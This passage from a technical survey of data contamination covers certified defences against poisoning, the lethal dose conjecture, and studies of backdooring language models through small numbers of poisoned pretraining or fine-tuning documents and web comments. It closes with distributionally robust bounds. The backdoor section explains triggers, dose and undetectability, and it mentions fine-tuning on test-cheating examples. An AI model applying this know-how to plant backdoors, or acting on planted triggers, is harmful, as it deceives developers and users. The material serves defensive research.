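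Exact certificates are so far practical only for very small problems. The experiments used linear models and between 80 and 320 training examples. On an artificial dataset of 100 examples, the solver found the provably worst attack within an hour only when the adversary could flip five labels or fewer. With more flips, it gave valid but inexact bounds. In the same experiments, earlier methods based on approximate ranges could not certify a correct prediction on any test example, because the datasets were so small.

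For linear classifiers and flipped labels, Gupta and colleagues compromise between speed and exactness. They split the training data into parts, compute exactly the fewest flips needed for a successful attack on each part, and add up these numbers. An attack on the whole dataset must also succeed on every part, so it needs at least that many flips. A separate search for a successful attack gives an upper limit on the number needed.

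Sosnin and colleagues suggest combining their range method with ensembles, which could also strengthen voting. If each of the 101 models in the earlier example were certified to keep its vote after one change to its part of the training data, the adversary would need at least two changes to flip each vote, and the prediction would survive 39 changes instead of 19.

### The lethal dose conjecture

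These certificates give lower bounds on how much poisoning a prediction survives. Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022), in *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning*, propose a general upper limit. They conjecture that if the most data-efficient learner needs n clean examples to label an input accurately, no learner with N training examples can tolerate more than order N/n poisoned ones. Under this conjecture, an adversary who knows the clean distribution can add and remove that many examples on average and reduce any learner's chance of labelling the input correctly to that of a random guess.

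Intuitively, if learning takes at least n examples and one in every n is poisoned, a sample of n examples will usually contain a poisoned one. Wang and colleagues make this more precise with two distributions that require different labels and lie within total variation distance δ of each other. A learner needs at least order 1/δ clean examples to tell them apart, but an adversary can hide the difference completely by changing a share δ of the examples on average.

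They prove matching bounds in three settings. In the easiest, the learner already knows which inputs belong together and only has to learn the name of each of k classes. This takes on the order of k examples, and poisoning a share on the order of 1/k defeats any learner. In the hardest, the learner must memorise unrelated labels for m inputs, and the same bounds hold with m in place of k. In the third, the classes follow normal distributions with equal spread. The limit is also consistent with learning-theory results on targeted poisoning. For an average error of e, a class of VC dimension d needs on the order of d/e clean examples and tolerates a poisoned share on the order of e/d.

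If the conjecture holds, partition aggregation is close to the best possible defence. A developer can split N examples into N/n parts, train an accurate model on each, and tolerate on the order of N/n changes. Tolerating more poisoning then requires models that learn from less data. Wang and colleagues tested this by also training the models on altered copies of their images, such as rotated or recoloured ones. On CIFAR-10, the models needed about half as much data for the same accuracy, and the vote tolerated about twice as many changes. On the traffic signs, they needed a quarter to a third as much data, and the vote tolerated more than three times as many changes.

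The conjecture concerns attacks on one input at a time. *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?* (2023) argues that the conjecture may overestimate the effect of attacks on overall accuracy, because one set of poisoned examples may not harm many test inputs at once. The conjecture also leaves the constant in front of N/n unspecified, so it doesn't give a breakdown point for any particular system.

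If labels are noisy, no single constant multiple of N/n can bound the number of flipped labels a prediction survives on every task. Suppose an input has two possible labels and the correct one appears 51% of the time. A learner needs about n = 1,140 clean labels to identify it three times out of four, so with N = 1,000,000 labels, N/n is about 880. Partition aggregation with 880 parts would typically produce a vote of 660 to 220 and survive about 220 flipped labels. Counting all the labels instead gives about 510,000 to 490,000, which survives nearly 10,000 flips, or 11 times N/n. That ratio grows without limit as the two labels become equally common.

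## Poisoned pretraining data in language models

Certificates based on voting require dozens to thousands of trained models, which is impractical for large language models. Researchers have instead poisoned training data and measured how much poison it takes to change a model's behaviour. A successful attack gives an upper limit on the breakdown point, as a decisive set of votes does for a leaderboard, but a failed attack doesn't establish a lower limit, because a better one might have worked.

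Language models see most of their training data during pretraining, when they learn to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a huge collection of text. Much of this text comes from public web pages, so anyone who can publish on the web can try to contaminate it. Most attacks studied so far aim to plant a backdoor that a chosen trigger activates.

### 250 documents at every size

For *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) pretrained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They trained each of four model sizes on about 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule for using compute efficiently, and also trained the two smaller sizes on half and twice that amount. They trained each of these eight combinations with 100, 250 and 500 poisoned documents inserted at random positions, and repeated every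 run three times in total.

The backdoor was meant to make a model produce gibberish after the trigger and write normally otherwise. Souly and colleagues measured its effect using perplexity, which is high when text is hard to predict. Text drawn at random from 50 equally likely tokens, for example, has a perplexity of 50. They had each model continue 300 test passages with and without the trigger, then compared the perplexity of the continuations. If the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50, the text had visibly deteriorated.

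The attack worked at every model size tested with 250 poisoned documents. The table gives the poisoned share of the training tokens and the perplexity figures. The perplexity figures come from a chart in the account of the study by Anthropic, an AI company whose researchers took part.

| Parameters | Training tokens | Share poisoned by 250 documents | Rise in perplexity late in training |
|---|---|---|---|
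| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | about 240 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.001% | 410 to 520 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | 400 to 500 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | 400 to 500 |

With 100 poisoned documents, the attack failed at every model size. In the smallest model, they made up about 0.0014% of the tokens, nearly nine times the share that was enough for the attack to succeed in the largest. The successes and failures can therefore be separated by a fixed number of documents between 100 and 250, but not by a fixed percentage. In runs with 500 poisoned documents, the backdoor appeared in models of every size after training on roughly 100 to 250 of them.

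If this pattern continues, the breakdown point, as a fraction of the data, goes to zero as the training set grows. The sample mean behaves the same way, with a breakdown point of 1/n.

In a second set of experiments, Souly and colleagues took a half-trained public model, Pythia, with 6.9 billion parameters, and continued its pretraining with poisoned data that planted a backdoor, making it switch from English to German. They varied the poisoned share between 0.1% and 5%, but success again depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had seen. Varying the amount of earlier clean training fourfold also made no clear difference.

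Packing many poisoned examples into the same training step made each one less effective. Souly and colleagues suggest that a model needs a certain number of successive updates to learn the behaviour, so the number of poisoned documents may partly be a proxy for the number of updates.

### Fine-tuning and further clean training

After pretraining, developers fine-tune a model on a much smaller set of examples, for instance to make it follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. Souly and colleagues also poisoned this stage, fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests unless the trigger was present. Increasing the dataset from 1,000 to 100,000 examples barely changed the number of poisoned examples required. A formula they fitted to these results implies that a dataset 100 times larger requires only about 10% more poisoned examples for an 80% success rate, though they warn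 that other formulas might fit equally well.

OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo gave similar results. With a language-switching backdoor, 50 to 90 poisoned examples were enough to raise the attack's success rate above 80% in datasets of 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 examples. These made up 5% to 9% of the smallest dataset and 0.05% to 0.09% of the largest.

Further training on clean data weakened the backdoors. In Pythia, the German backdoor faded slowly over at least 1,700 more steps. The speed depended on how the poison had been mixed into the data, though three cases were too few to show a pattern. In Llama, when all the poison came at the start of fine-tuning, 100,000 later clean examples reduced the backdoor's success rate to nearly zero.

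Training against the unwanted behaviour worked faster. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned the poisoned GPT-3.5 Turbo models on German questions with English answers, as a stand-in for safety training. About 100 such examples lowered the attack's success rate to below 30%, and similar training lowered it to near zero in Pythia.

These results limit what the 250-document finding implies for a finished product. Souly and colleagues did not give their pretrained models realistic safety training, and they tested only simple behaviours. Anthropic adds that the pattern may not hold for larger models or more harmful behaviours.

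A later study, *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), does include the full training process. The researchers pretrained models with up to 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, then trained them on clean data to carry out tasks on a computer. The backdoor was meant to make the finished agent run a harmful command. It survived the clean training, but with one kind of trigger its strength depended heavily on the amount of poison. When 0.1% of the tokens were poisoned, the 4-billion-parameter agent ran the command at least once in 32 attempts on 20% of test prompts. That figure was 0.8% when 0.01% of the tokens were poisoned and 1.4% when 0.0005% were. Hu and colleagues attribute the difference between these two lower rates to noise, because they trained only one model at each rate.

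The lowest rate still amounted to 2,500 documents, ten times the number that reliably produced gibberish in the earlier study. The number of documents needed therefore depends on the behaviour and on later training, even if it does not depend on dataset size.

### Why a tiny share can be enough

A simple calculation may explain why more clean data did not protect these models. Suppose that every poisoned document contains the trigger and that a fraction s of clean documents contains it by chance. If a fraction ε of all documents is poisoned, the share of poison among documents containing the trigger is

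ε / (ε + (1−ε)s).

This is close to 1 for a rare trigger, however small ε is. The next table uses ε = 0.00016%, the figure for the largest model in the study by Souly and colleagues, and assumes that clean and poisoned documents are about equally long.

| Clean documents that contain the trigger | Poisoned share of documents with the trigger |
|---|---|
| none | 100% |
| 1 in 10 million | 94% |
| 1 in a million | 62% |
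| 1 in 100,000 | 14% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.16% |

If all the poison contains the trigger, it outnumbers clean data among inputs with the trigger once the contamination fraction ε exceeds s/(1+s), where s is the trigger's frequency in clean data. The limit for learning from malicious examples has the same form, e/(1+e), where e is the target error. Targeted poisoning exploits rare inputs in the same way.

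The calculation also shows why the number of poisoned documents could matter more than their share. If the trigger never occurs in clean text, adding clean text leaves the slice entirely poisoned. If the trigger occurs in one clean document in ten million, 250 poisoned documents remain the majority of the slice until the corpus reaches 2.5 billion documents. Above that size, an attacker would need more than 250 to keep that majority.

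Souly and colleagues did not test this explanation. An experiment could do so by varying how often the trigger appears in clean text. If the explanation is right, the number of poisoned documents needed should stay constant for rare triggers but grow with the dataset for common ones.

Theoretical work on classifiers supports parts of the argument. *Demystifying Poisoning Backdoor Attacks from a Statistical Perspective* (2023) proves that a backdoor trigger of a given size works best when it shifts inputs in the direction in which clean data thin out fastest. *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks* (2025) describes an earlier bound on the number of poisoned examples needed for linear classifiers. The bound depends on the VC dimension and the permitted error, but not on the size of the training set. For 100 features and a 5% error, it is on the order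 of 2,000 examples.

Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) report in *Diluting Poisoned Fine-Tuning Data Can Strengthen Its Effect* that adding clean data can strengthen a backdoor. They fine-tuned a model on examples of cheating at programming tasks, all with a prompt that told the model to care only about passing the tests. Under that prompt, the model gave misaligned responses about 7% of the time, roughly the same rate as before fine-tuning. When they mixed in clean examples with an ordinary prompt, so that 20% of the data was poisoned, the rate rose to 16%.

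The proposed explanation is that in the poisoned data alone, the trigger and the task always occur together, and the model tends to associate the bad behaviour with the task. Clean examples contain the same task without the trigger or the bad behaviour, so the model associates the behaviour with the trigger instead. The experiments used small models and specially constructed datasets, so it is unclear how often this happens in practice.

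The slice calculation does not explain why 250 documents worked but 100 did not, because it gives the same answer for both if the trigger never occurs naturally. A model evidently needs some minimum exposure to learn the behaviour. The calculation also does not explain why the German questions with English answers weakened the backdoor, even though they contained no trigger. It treats inputs with the trigger as separate from all others, but a neural network uses the same parameters for both.

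Average performance can hold steady even when behaviour on the slice of inputs containing the trigger has completely broken down. If one input in ten million contains the trigger by chance, failing on all of them raises the average failure rate by at most 0.00001 percentage points. A test set of 3,000 random inputs has a 0.03% chance of including one. A certificate that the system fails on fewer than 0.1% of clean inputs could therefore be correct even though the system always fails when the trigger appears.

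Benchmark results are consistent with this. A poisoned Pythia model stayed within one percentage point of the original on eight standard benchmarks. In the later study by Hu and colleagues, the poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% on general benchmarks after pretraining, compared with 58.3% for the clean one.

### Damage to average quality

Poison without a hidden target can also make a model worse at ordinary text. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-Training Data Poisoning*, measured this damage in models with 135 million to 1.3 billion parameters. They inserted random text or sudden changes of language at various rates, usually higher than in studies of backdoors. They then compared each poisoned model with a clean model of the same design after the same amount of training, using only clean test text. If Δ is the relative increase in perplexity,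 their results approximately follow a power law,

Δ = Cε^a.

The exponent a was not a whole number. It changed during training, and by the end both a and C were higher in larger models.

Simple theory predicts an exponent of exactly 2. Suppose a model has a single parameter θ, its loss on clean data is θ², and its loss on poison is (θ−1)². The loss on the mixture is

(1−ε)θ² + ε(θ−1)²,

which is lowest at θ = ε. The clean loss there is ε², so 1% poison raises it by only 0.0001. Halder and colleagues prove that the same pattern holds generally when the losses are smooth enough and the clean model is at a well-defined minimum. Poison shifts the parameters in proportion to ε, but the clean loss is flat at its minimum, so it rises only in proportion to ε².

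Heavy-tailed data can change the exponent. Suppose much of what a model must learn comes from rare examples with very large values, and the chance that a value exceeds t is t^(−q). The learner clips values at some level τ to limit the effect of poison. Clipping removes a part of the clean signal of order τ^(−(q−1)), while the remaining effect of the poison is of order ετ. The best compromise is to set τ at about ε^(−1/q), which makes both errors of order ε^(1−1/q). The loss grows with the square of the error, so

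a = 2 − 2/q.

The error here has the same form as the rate for estimating a mean from heavy-tailed data.

This calculation assumes plenty of clean data about every feature. If each feature appears in only a few examples, a single poisoned example can ruin what the model learns about it. The contamination fraction then determines how many features are ruined, rather than how badly each one is damaged. The exponent becomes q/(q+2), which is 0.5 for q = 2, compared with 1 when data are plentiful. Simulations by Halder and colleagues confirmed both values. As in the slice calculation, a little poison can dominate where clean data are scarce.

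To see how much the exponent matters, suppose that 1% poison raises perplexity by 5%. The table extends each power law from that hypothetical point and gives the breakdown point of a guarantee that perplexity rises by at most 1%.

| Case | Exponent a | Increase in perplexity at 0.1% poison | Increase at 0.00016% poison | Breakdown point for a 1% limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smooth theory | 2 | 0.05% | below 0.000001% | 0.45% |
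| Heavy tails (q = 2), plentiful data | 1 | 0.5% | 0.0008% | 0.2% |
| Heavy tails (q = 2), scarce data | 0.5 | 1.6% | 0.06% | 0.04% |

The exponent changes the breakdown point by a factor of about eleven, but even in the worst case, the amount of poison that backdoored the 13-billion-parameter model would raise average perplexity by less than 0.1%. Developers who monitor only average quality would be very unlikely to notice it.

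The link between heavy tails and real language models is still a hypothesis. Pretraining does not explicitly clip the data, but Halder and colleagues argue that stopping after a limited time has a similar effect, because the model has not yet learned the directions in which its loss changes slowly. Stopping early also leaves the model slightly short of its minimum, which adds a term proportional to ε. Over a limited range of ε, a sum of ε and ε² terms can look like a single power between 1 and 2, so a fractional exponent alone doesn't prove that heavy tails are responsible. Halder and colleagues argue that the linear term cannot account for the pattern in their larger models, but they caution that the law may not extend to very small ε.

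### How much poison could reach a training set

Whether 250 documents is realistic depends on how much text an outsider can get into a training set. Souly and colleagues cite an estimate by Nicholas Carlini and others that an attacker could alter up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's text, enough to poison about 0.27% of Dolma, an open training dataset. But Wikipedia supplies only 0.067% of the documents in the newer Dolma 3, so an attacker who altered only Wikipedia could poison at most that share.

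Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, considered comments on ordinary web pages instead. They estimated how often an inserted comment would reach a training set by multiplying three probabilities:

1. A page has public comments. They found comments on 3.4% of 181,857 pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that many developers use.
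2. The comment remains when software extracts the text from the page. This happened 71.9% of the time.
3. The page passes the filters that developers use to remove spam, text in other languages and low-quality writing. With the filters from Dolma 3, 5.5% of pages passed.

The product is about 0.13% of crawled pages. Graf and colleagues worked with saved copies of pages and posted nothing on real websites. They replaced existing comments with test comments averaging 37.5 words, then ran the pages through the extraction software and filters.

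At this rate, an attacker would have to target about 190,000 random pages from the archive to get 250 documents into a training set, which Graf and colleagues consider feasible with automated tools. Other routes are much less promising. They examined more than a million advertising slots and found no advertisers' text that would reach a training set, because web pages load advertisements separately.

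The figure of 0.13% is a share of all crawled pages, and it can't be used as ε because the filters remove most clean pages too. Pages with their original comments passed the filters 7.2% of the time. If other clean pages pass at the same rate, pages with inserted comments could make up about 1.9% of the remaining documents. A comment is only a small part of a page, so if pages have 1,000 words, the inserted comments would make up about 0.07% of the remaining text. Both figures are for an attacker who comments on every page that has comments, so they are closer to upper limits than to likely amounts.

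That ceiling may still be too high, because many websites restrict who can comment. In a separate count, Graf and colleagues found that only 23% of pages with comments accepted them without an account. Counting only those pages would reduce the 0.13% to about 0.03%. Websites may also block automated posts in ways that aren't visible in a saved copy. An attacker could raise the figure, however, by targeting pages that are likely to pass the filters. Large AI companies use their own crawlers and filters, which could make the true figure higher or lower.

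Combining the 0.13% directly with the 250-document result would also be a mistake, because the test comments were fluent questions and answers, whereas the backdoor documents contained gibberish. Some developers have a language model rewrite web pages before training on them. When Graf and colleagues tested this step, 1.2% of gibberish backdoors survived, compared with 65% of fluent claims that one company was better than another. Fluent falsehoods may therefore be a more realistic threat than gibberish backdoors, which are the easiest to study.

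### How much instruction tuning removes

To measure the effect of such claims, Graf and colleagues pretrained models with 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters on text that included comments favouring one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus. They then checked how often each model gave a higher probability to a statement favouring the chosen company than to the same statement with the names swapped. Clean models did so 51% to 57% of the time. The table gives the increase over a clean model of the same size, in percentage points, before and after instruction tuning on clean data.

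| Parameters | 0.1% poison, before | 0.1% poison, after | 0.001% poison, before | 0.001% poison, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 18.6 | 7.4 | 3.0 | 1.8 |
| 260 million | 19.6 | 4.9 | 6.5 | 4.2 |
| 709 million | 20.7 | 0.9 | 11.1 | 1.5 |
| 1.3 billion | 19.0 | 2.6 | 11.2 | 2.3 |

Before instruction tuning, poisoning 0.1% of the training data had about the same effect on models of every size, but at 0.001% the effect was greater on larger models. Larger models trained on more text, so 0.001% was about 520,000 tokens for the largest model and 26,000 for the smallest. This fits the finding that the amount of poison matters more than its share of the data, although larger models may also have learned more from each poisoned example.

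Instruction tuning weakened the effect most in the larger models. At 0.1% poison, the smallest model kept about 40% of the original shift, while the two largest kept less than 15%. The remaining shift of two or three percentage points may be partly noise, because the test used only 20 new comparisons for each pair of companies.

Hu and colleagues found the opposite trend for backdoors. With the more effective of their two triggers and 0.1% poison, the success rate after all the clean training was 13% for the 600-million-parameter model, 52% for the 1.7-billion-parameter model and 93% for the 4-billion-parameter model.

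The slice calculation suggests one reason for the difference, though neither study tested it. Clean training examples almost never contain a backdoor's trigger, so they give the model little direct evidence against the backdoor. A preference between two well-known companies affects answers to ordinary questions, so training the model to answer them in a balanced way could change that preference. But the two studies also used different models, clean training and measures of success, so the cause of the opposite trends remains unclear.

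Under the lethal dose conjecture, the best possible defence could tolerate more poisoned examples as the training set grows. Ordinary pretraining showed no such gain in experiments by Souly and colleagues. In those experiments, 250 poisoned documents were still enough to compromise the largest model, which was trained on more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest.

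## Rare adversarial inputs in deployment, and how divergence balls treat them

Bad data can also arrive after training and testing are over, among the inputs that a finished system receives in use. Suppose evaluators have certified that a system fails on at most a fraction p of clean inputs, and an adversary then supplies a share ε of its inputs. In the worst case the system fails on every hostile input, so its overall failure rate can reach

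(1−ε)p + ε.

If the required failure rate is t, the guarantee breaks down once this expression passes t, which happens at

ε = (t−p)/(1−p).

Passing all 3,000 test cases certified a failure rate of at most about 0.1%. If the required rate is 1%, that certificate breaks down when about 0.9% of deployment inputs are adversarial. It held under nearly 90% Huber contamination of the test set because the adversary there added passes, whereas in deployment the adversary adds failures.

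An adversary may need little skill to reach this bound. Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020) point out in *Beyond Perturbations* that an adversary who finds one input that a classifier gets wrong can repeat it. If only a fraction s of hostile inputs succeed, the limit on ε rises to (t−p)/(s−p), which is about 9% when s is 10%. But estimates of s come from known attacks, and s will rise as attackers learn which ones work.

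The attacker also has some control over ε. A system that gets a million ordinary queries a day reaches the 0.9% limit with about 9,100 hostile ones, which a single automated script could send. A developer who relies on this guarantee therefore needs to limit how many queries each user can make.

### What the average hides

At ε = 0.001%, the bound on the failure rate rises only from 0.1% to 0.101%, but a million queries then contain about ten hostile ones. Monitoring the failure rate would not reveal these ten, because a million queries also produce about 1,000 ordinary failures, and that number typically varies by 30 or so from one batch of a million to the next. If an ordinary failure is a wrong date and a hostile query leaks a customer's records, the hostile queries could do more harm than all the ordinary failures.

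A developer could instead require a 95% chance that no attack succeeds in a million queries. If every hostile input succeeds, the chance of no successful attack is (1−ε)^1,000,000, which falls below 95% when about one query in 20 million is hostile. For N queries the limit is about 0.05/N, so this breakdown point approaches zero as the number of queries grows.

Averaging losses instead of counting failures takes severity into account. If the average loss on clean inputs is L, the largest possible loss is M, and a fraction ε of inputs is hostile, the average loss in deployment can reach (1−ε)L + εM. Suppose L is $1 and M is $1 million. Hostile inputs at a rate of 0.001% can then raise the average loss to about $11, and a guarantee that it stays below $2 fails at about one hostile query in a million.

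If the loss has no upper limit, the worst-case average is infinite for every ε above zero, as is the maximum bias of a sample mean. *From Distributional Robustness to Robust Statistics* (Chan, Van Parys and Bennouna, 2024) shows that this can happen even without an adversary, because a finite sample cannot rule out a very rare, enormous loss. One remedy is to cap the loss itself, for instance by limiting how much money an automated agent can transfer.

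### One certificate in four neighbourhoods

The mixture bound is a special case of finding the worst expected loss over a set of distributions around P. Distributionally robust optimisation chooses the model that minimises this worst-case loss. *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann, 2024) traces the approach to Herbert Scarf's 1958 study of how much stock to order when only the mean and variance of demand are known, and credits Huber with the term "distributional robustness".

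Many of these sets are divergence balls, which contain every distribution Q whose f-divergence from P is at most a chosen radius. F-divergences are also used to certify ensembles against poisoning. Two common choices are the chi-squared divergence, which is the average of (Q/P − 1)² over inputs from P, and the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the average of ln(Q/P) over inputs from Q. Here Q/P is the ratio of an input's probability under Q to its probability under P.

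An adversary limited to either ball does best by making all failing inputs more common by one factor and all passing inputs rarer by another. Only the clean failure rate p and the new rate q then matter. For a radius r, the chi-squared ball requires

(q−p)² / (p(1−p)) ≤ r, which gives q ≤ p + √(r p(1−p)).

The Kullback–Leibler ball requires

q ln(q/p) + (1−q) ln((1−q)/(1−p)) ≤ r,

which a computer can solve for q. The table gives the worst failure rate in four neighbourhoods of radius 0.01, for four clean failure rates.

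| Neighbourhood | p = 1% | p = 0.1% | p = 0.0001% | p = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huber contamination | 1.99% | 1.10% | 1.00% | 1% |
| Total variation | 2.00% | 1.10% | 1.00% | 1% |
| Chi-squared | 1.99% | 0.42% | 0.01% | 0 |
| Kullback–Leibler | 2.70% | 0.82% | 0.16% | 0 |

At p = 1%, the four answers are similar and the Kullback–Leibler ball is the most cautious, but both results depend on the particular numbers. The chi-squared bound is close to Huber's only because the radius happens to equal p. For a system that fails once in a million inputs, the chi-squared bound is a hundredth of Huber's.

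The radius in Huber's model is not comparable to a chi-squared radius. Huber's radius is the share of inputs that can be contaminated, and doubling it doubles the possible increase in the failure rate. A chi-squared radius limits the chi-squared divergence between two distributions, and it has to quadruple to double the possible increase.

For a small radius r, *Distributionally Robust Optimization and Robust Statistics* approximates the worst-case loss under chi-squared, Kullback–Leibler and other smooth divergences as the average loss plus a multiple of √r times the standard deviation of the loss. *Robustness Measures in Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2025) also finds that sensitivity to these divergences is the standard deviation. In a total variation ball, the adversary instead moves probability from the smallest loss to the largest, so the increase depends on the range of the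 loss. A serious failure that almost never happens on clean inputs adds little to the standard deviation but can determine the range.

Breakdown points expressed as radii are equally hard to compare. With p = 0.1% and a required rate of 1%, the guarantee breaks down at a radius of 0.009 for Huber contamination and total variation, 0.014 for Kullback–Leibler and 0.081 for chi-squared. A developer who reported the chi-squared radius instead of the Huber radius would seem to have a system nine times as robust, although the certificate is the same.

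### Inputs that clean data never contain

The last column of the table concerns a system that never fails on inputs from P but may fail on others. Huber's adversary can send those other inputs, so the failure rate can reach 1%. In the chi-squared and Kullback–Leibler balls, the rate stays at zero for any radius. Both divergences are infinite if Q gives any probability to inputs that have probability zero under P, so these balls contain only reweighted versions of P.

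Goldwasser and colleagues give the example of a classifier trained before 2019 to find abnormal lung scans. Its training data contained no cases of COVID-19, so it may miss them. Reweighting the older scans cannot produce a scan of the new disease. Many attacks on AI systems pose the same problem, because an attacker looks for inputs unlike those in the test set.

The problem is worse when the ball is centred on a test set instead of P. The ball then contains only reweightings of the recorded cases. If all 3,000 cases passed, the worst failure rate in a chi-squared or Kullback–Leibler ball of any size is zero, below the 0.1% that sampling error alone allows.

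Swapping P and Q in the formulas changes this. Kuhn and colleagues list the divergences that can remain finite when Q contains new inputs, and the list includes the swapped versions of both Kullback–Leibler and chi-squared. At the same radius of 0.01, the swapped versions also give different worst failure rates from the originals. For p = 1%, the worst failure rate is 3.1% for swapped Kullback–Leibler and 2.6% for swapped chi-squared. For p = 0, both give just under 1%.

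As Chan and colleagues note, a swapped Kullback–Leibler ball of radius r lets the adversary put a share 1−e^(−r) of the probability on any input. For a record of 3,000 cases with no failures and r = ln(20)/3,000, this share is 0.0998%, which is exactly the usual 95% upper bound on the failure rate. Anyone reporting a Kullback–Leibler radius therefore has to state the direction of the divergence.

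Huber's set can also be written as a limit on the ratio of Q to P. It consists of exactly those distributions for which

Q(A) ≥ (1−ε)P(A) for every event A.

Every Huber mixture satisfies this condition, a fact already used in comparing Huber's model with the total variation ball. Conversely, if Q satisfies it, then (Q − (1−ε)P)/ε is nonnegative and has total mass 1, so it is a probability distribution. Mixing it with P in the proportions ε and 1−ε gives Q, so Q is a Huber mixture.

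Huber's condition sets a lower bound on the probability of each familiar input but no upper bound on new ones. Setting an upper bound instead gives a very different set of distributions. *Nearly-Linear uncertainty measures* (2019) discusses the pari-mutuel model, which comes from horse betting and requires Q(A) ≤ (1+δ)P(A). With δ = 0.01, a failure rate of 1% can rise only to 1.01%, and a failure rate of zero stays at zero.

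Divergence balls are more useful when the mix of familiar inputs changes. Suppose a system fails on 5% of inputs in a minority language and 0.5% of all others. If the minority language makes up 10% of test inputs, the overall failure rate is 0.95%. If that share grows to 30% in deployment, the rate rises to 1.85%. The smallest neighbourhoods that contain this change have a radius of 0.44 for chi-squared and 22% for Huber contamination. Using only the 0.95% test failure rate and these radii, the chi-squared ball gives a bound of 7.4% and Huber's model gives 23%. Both bounds are valid, but Huber's is looser because it allows for new inputs, which this change does not involve.

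### Charging for distance

A Wasserstein ball limits the average distance that an adversary can move probability mass. With a limit of 0.01, the adversary can move 1% of the inputs by a distance of 1, or 0.1% of them by a distance of 10.

Such a ball can include distributions with new inputs, but how much the failure rate can rise depends on how far the passing inputs are from the failing ones. For the system with p = 1%, the failure rate can rise to 11% if every passing input lies at a distance of 0.1 from the nearest failure, but only to 1.1% if that distance is 10. The certified failure rate contains no information about these distances, so it cannot give a Wasserstein bound by itself.

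Limiting the average distance that inputs move can keep the worst-case average loss finite even when the loss has no upper limit. Suppose the limit is 0.01 and the loss grows by at most K for each unit that an input moves. Moving a share x of the inputs by a distance of 0.01/x then adds at most K × 0.01 to the average loss, however small x is. If the loss grows with the square of the distance, the same move can add about 0.0001/x, which grows without limit as x shrinks. Bounding such a loss therefore requires a limit on the average squared distance.

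According to *Distributionally Robust Optimization and Robust Statistics*, the worst expected loss for some linear models is the average loss on the data plus the radius times the size of the model's coefficients. This formula applies if the loss grows no faster than the error and the adversary can change only the inputs. Minimising the sum is called regularisation, which penalises large coefficients because they make predictions sensitive to small changes in the input.

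### Contamination before a decision and shift after it

Robust statistics and distributionally robust optimisation both address a gap between two distributions, but they often treat extreme data in opposite ways. In *Distributionally Robust Optimization and Robust Statistics*, Blanchet, Li, Lin and Zhang attribute this difference to the order of events.

When contamination happens before the decision, the adversary moves first. The statistician sees the damaged data, knows that the target is the clean distribution, and can try to undo the damage. A natural method is to search over every plausible way of cleaning the data and pick the estimate and the cleaning that fit together best. This is a min–min problem because the statistician chooses both.

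When the shift happens after the decision, the statistician chooses a model using clean data, and the adversary can then look at that model and pick the distribution on which it does worst. The statistician therefore minimises the worst-case loss, which is a min–max problem.

Take the five measurements used earlier, but suppose the last one is 98 instead of 18:

11, 12, 14, 15, 98.

Their mean is 30. Suppose the statistician wants to minimise squared error and allows for 20% contamination. If the contamination has already happened, the best-fitting way to clean the data is to drop 98, and the estimate is 13. If the data are clean but an adversary may add 20% more of any recorded value in future, the worst choice is more 98s. The estimate that minimises the worst expected squared error is then

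0.8 × 30 + 0.2 × 98 = 43.6.

The same measurement raises the estimate in one case and has no effect in the other. If the numbers are river levels, 13 is the better summary when 98 is a typing error, and 43.6 is better when 98 was a real flood and floods are becoming more common.

Training against the worst case in a divergence ball can make the effects of contamination worse. Suppose a model fits all its training examples except for 1% that have wrong labels. A chi-squared ball of radius 0.01 lets the adversary raise the failure rate from 1% to 1.99% by almost doubling the weight of those examples. Training against this worst case pushes the model to fit the wrong labels. On clean data the extra weight can help, because the hard examples may come from a small group on which the model performs poorly.

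Chan and colleagues argue that the two approaches conflict mainly because distributionally robust optimisation usually assumes nothing about the clean distribution. If P can have any shape, 98 might be a genuine observation and there is no reason to discard it, but if P is normal with a standard deviation of about 3, 98 is almost certainly not genuine.

The method starts with a set of distributions that allows for both sampling error and an adversary who moves a share of the probability before the sample is drawn. This is provably the smallest confidence set with the required guarantee. The method then keeps only the distributions in the assumed family. For a large class of single-peaked distributions with an unknown centre, including the normal, the result is never wider than an interval based on Huber's 1964 estimator. The usual worst-case methods are therefore cautious because they don't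 assume a family for P, rather than because they plan for the worst case.

### Small changes to every input and large changes to a few

A deployment can change every input slightly and a few inputs completely. For example, a new camera may slightly alter every image, while a few images show something entirely new. *Conformal Prediction under Lévy-Prokhorov Distribution Shifts* (Aolaritei, Jordan and colleagues, 2025) studies sets of distributions that allow for both kinds of change. The adversary first moves every input by up to δ, then moves a share ε of the probability anywhere. When δ = 0, the set is the total variation ball.

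They apply the idea to prediction sets, where the calibration data are clean but the inputs change in deployment. This does more harm than contaminated calibration data with clean inputs in deployment. With a 90% target, 10% Huber contamination in deployment can lower overall coverage to 0.9 × 90% = 81%, because the sets may miss every adversarial example. The same contamination in the calibration data can lower coverage on clean inputs to 88.9%.

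Suppose the clean scores have distribution F, and the changes move every score by up to δ and a share ε of the scores arbitrarily far. If the cutoff is q, the lowest possible coverage is

F(q−δ) − ε.

To restore coverage of 1−α, the evaluator adds δ to the (1−α+ε) quantile of the clean scores. The table shows the effect for a 90% target, assuming unlimited calibration data and normal clean errors with standard deviation 1.

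| Shift of every score, δ | Share moved anywhere, ε | Lowest coverage without correction | Interval length after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 90% | 3.29 |
| 0.1 | 0% | 87.8% | 3.49 |
| 0 | 5% | 85% | 3.92 |
| 0.1 | 5% | 82.8% | 4.12 |
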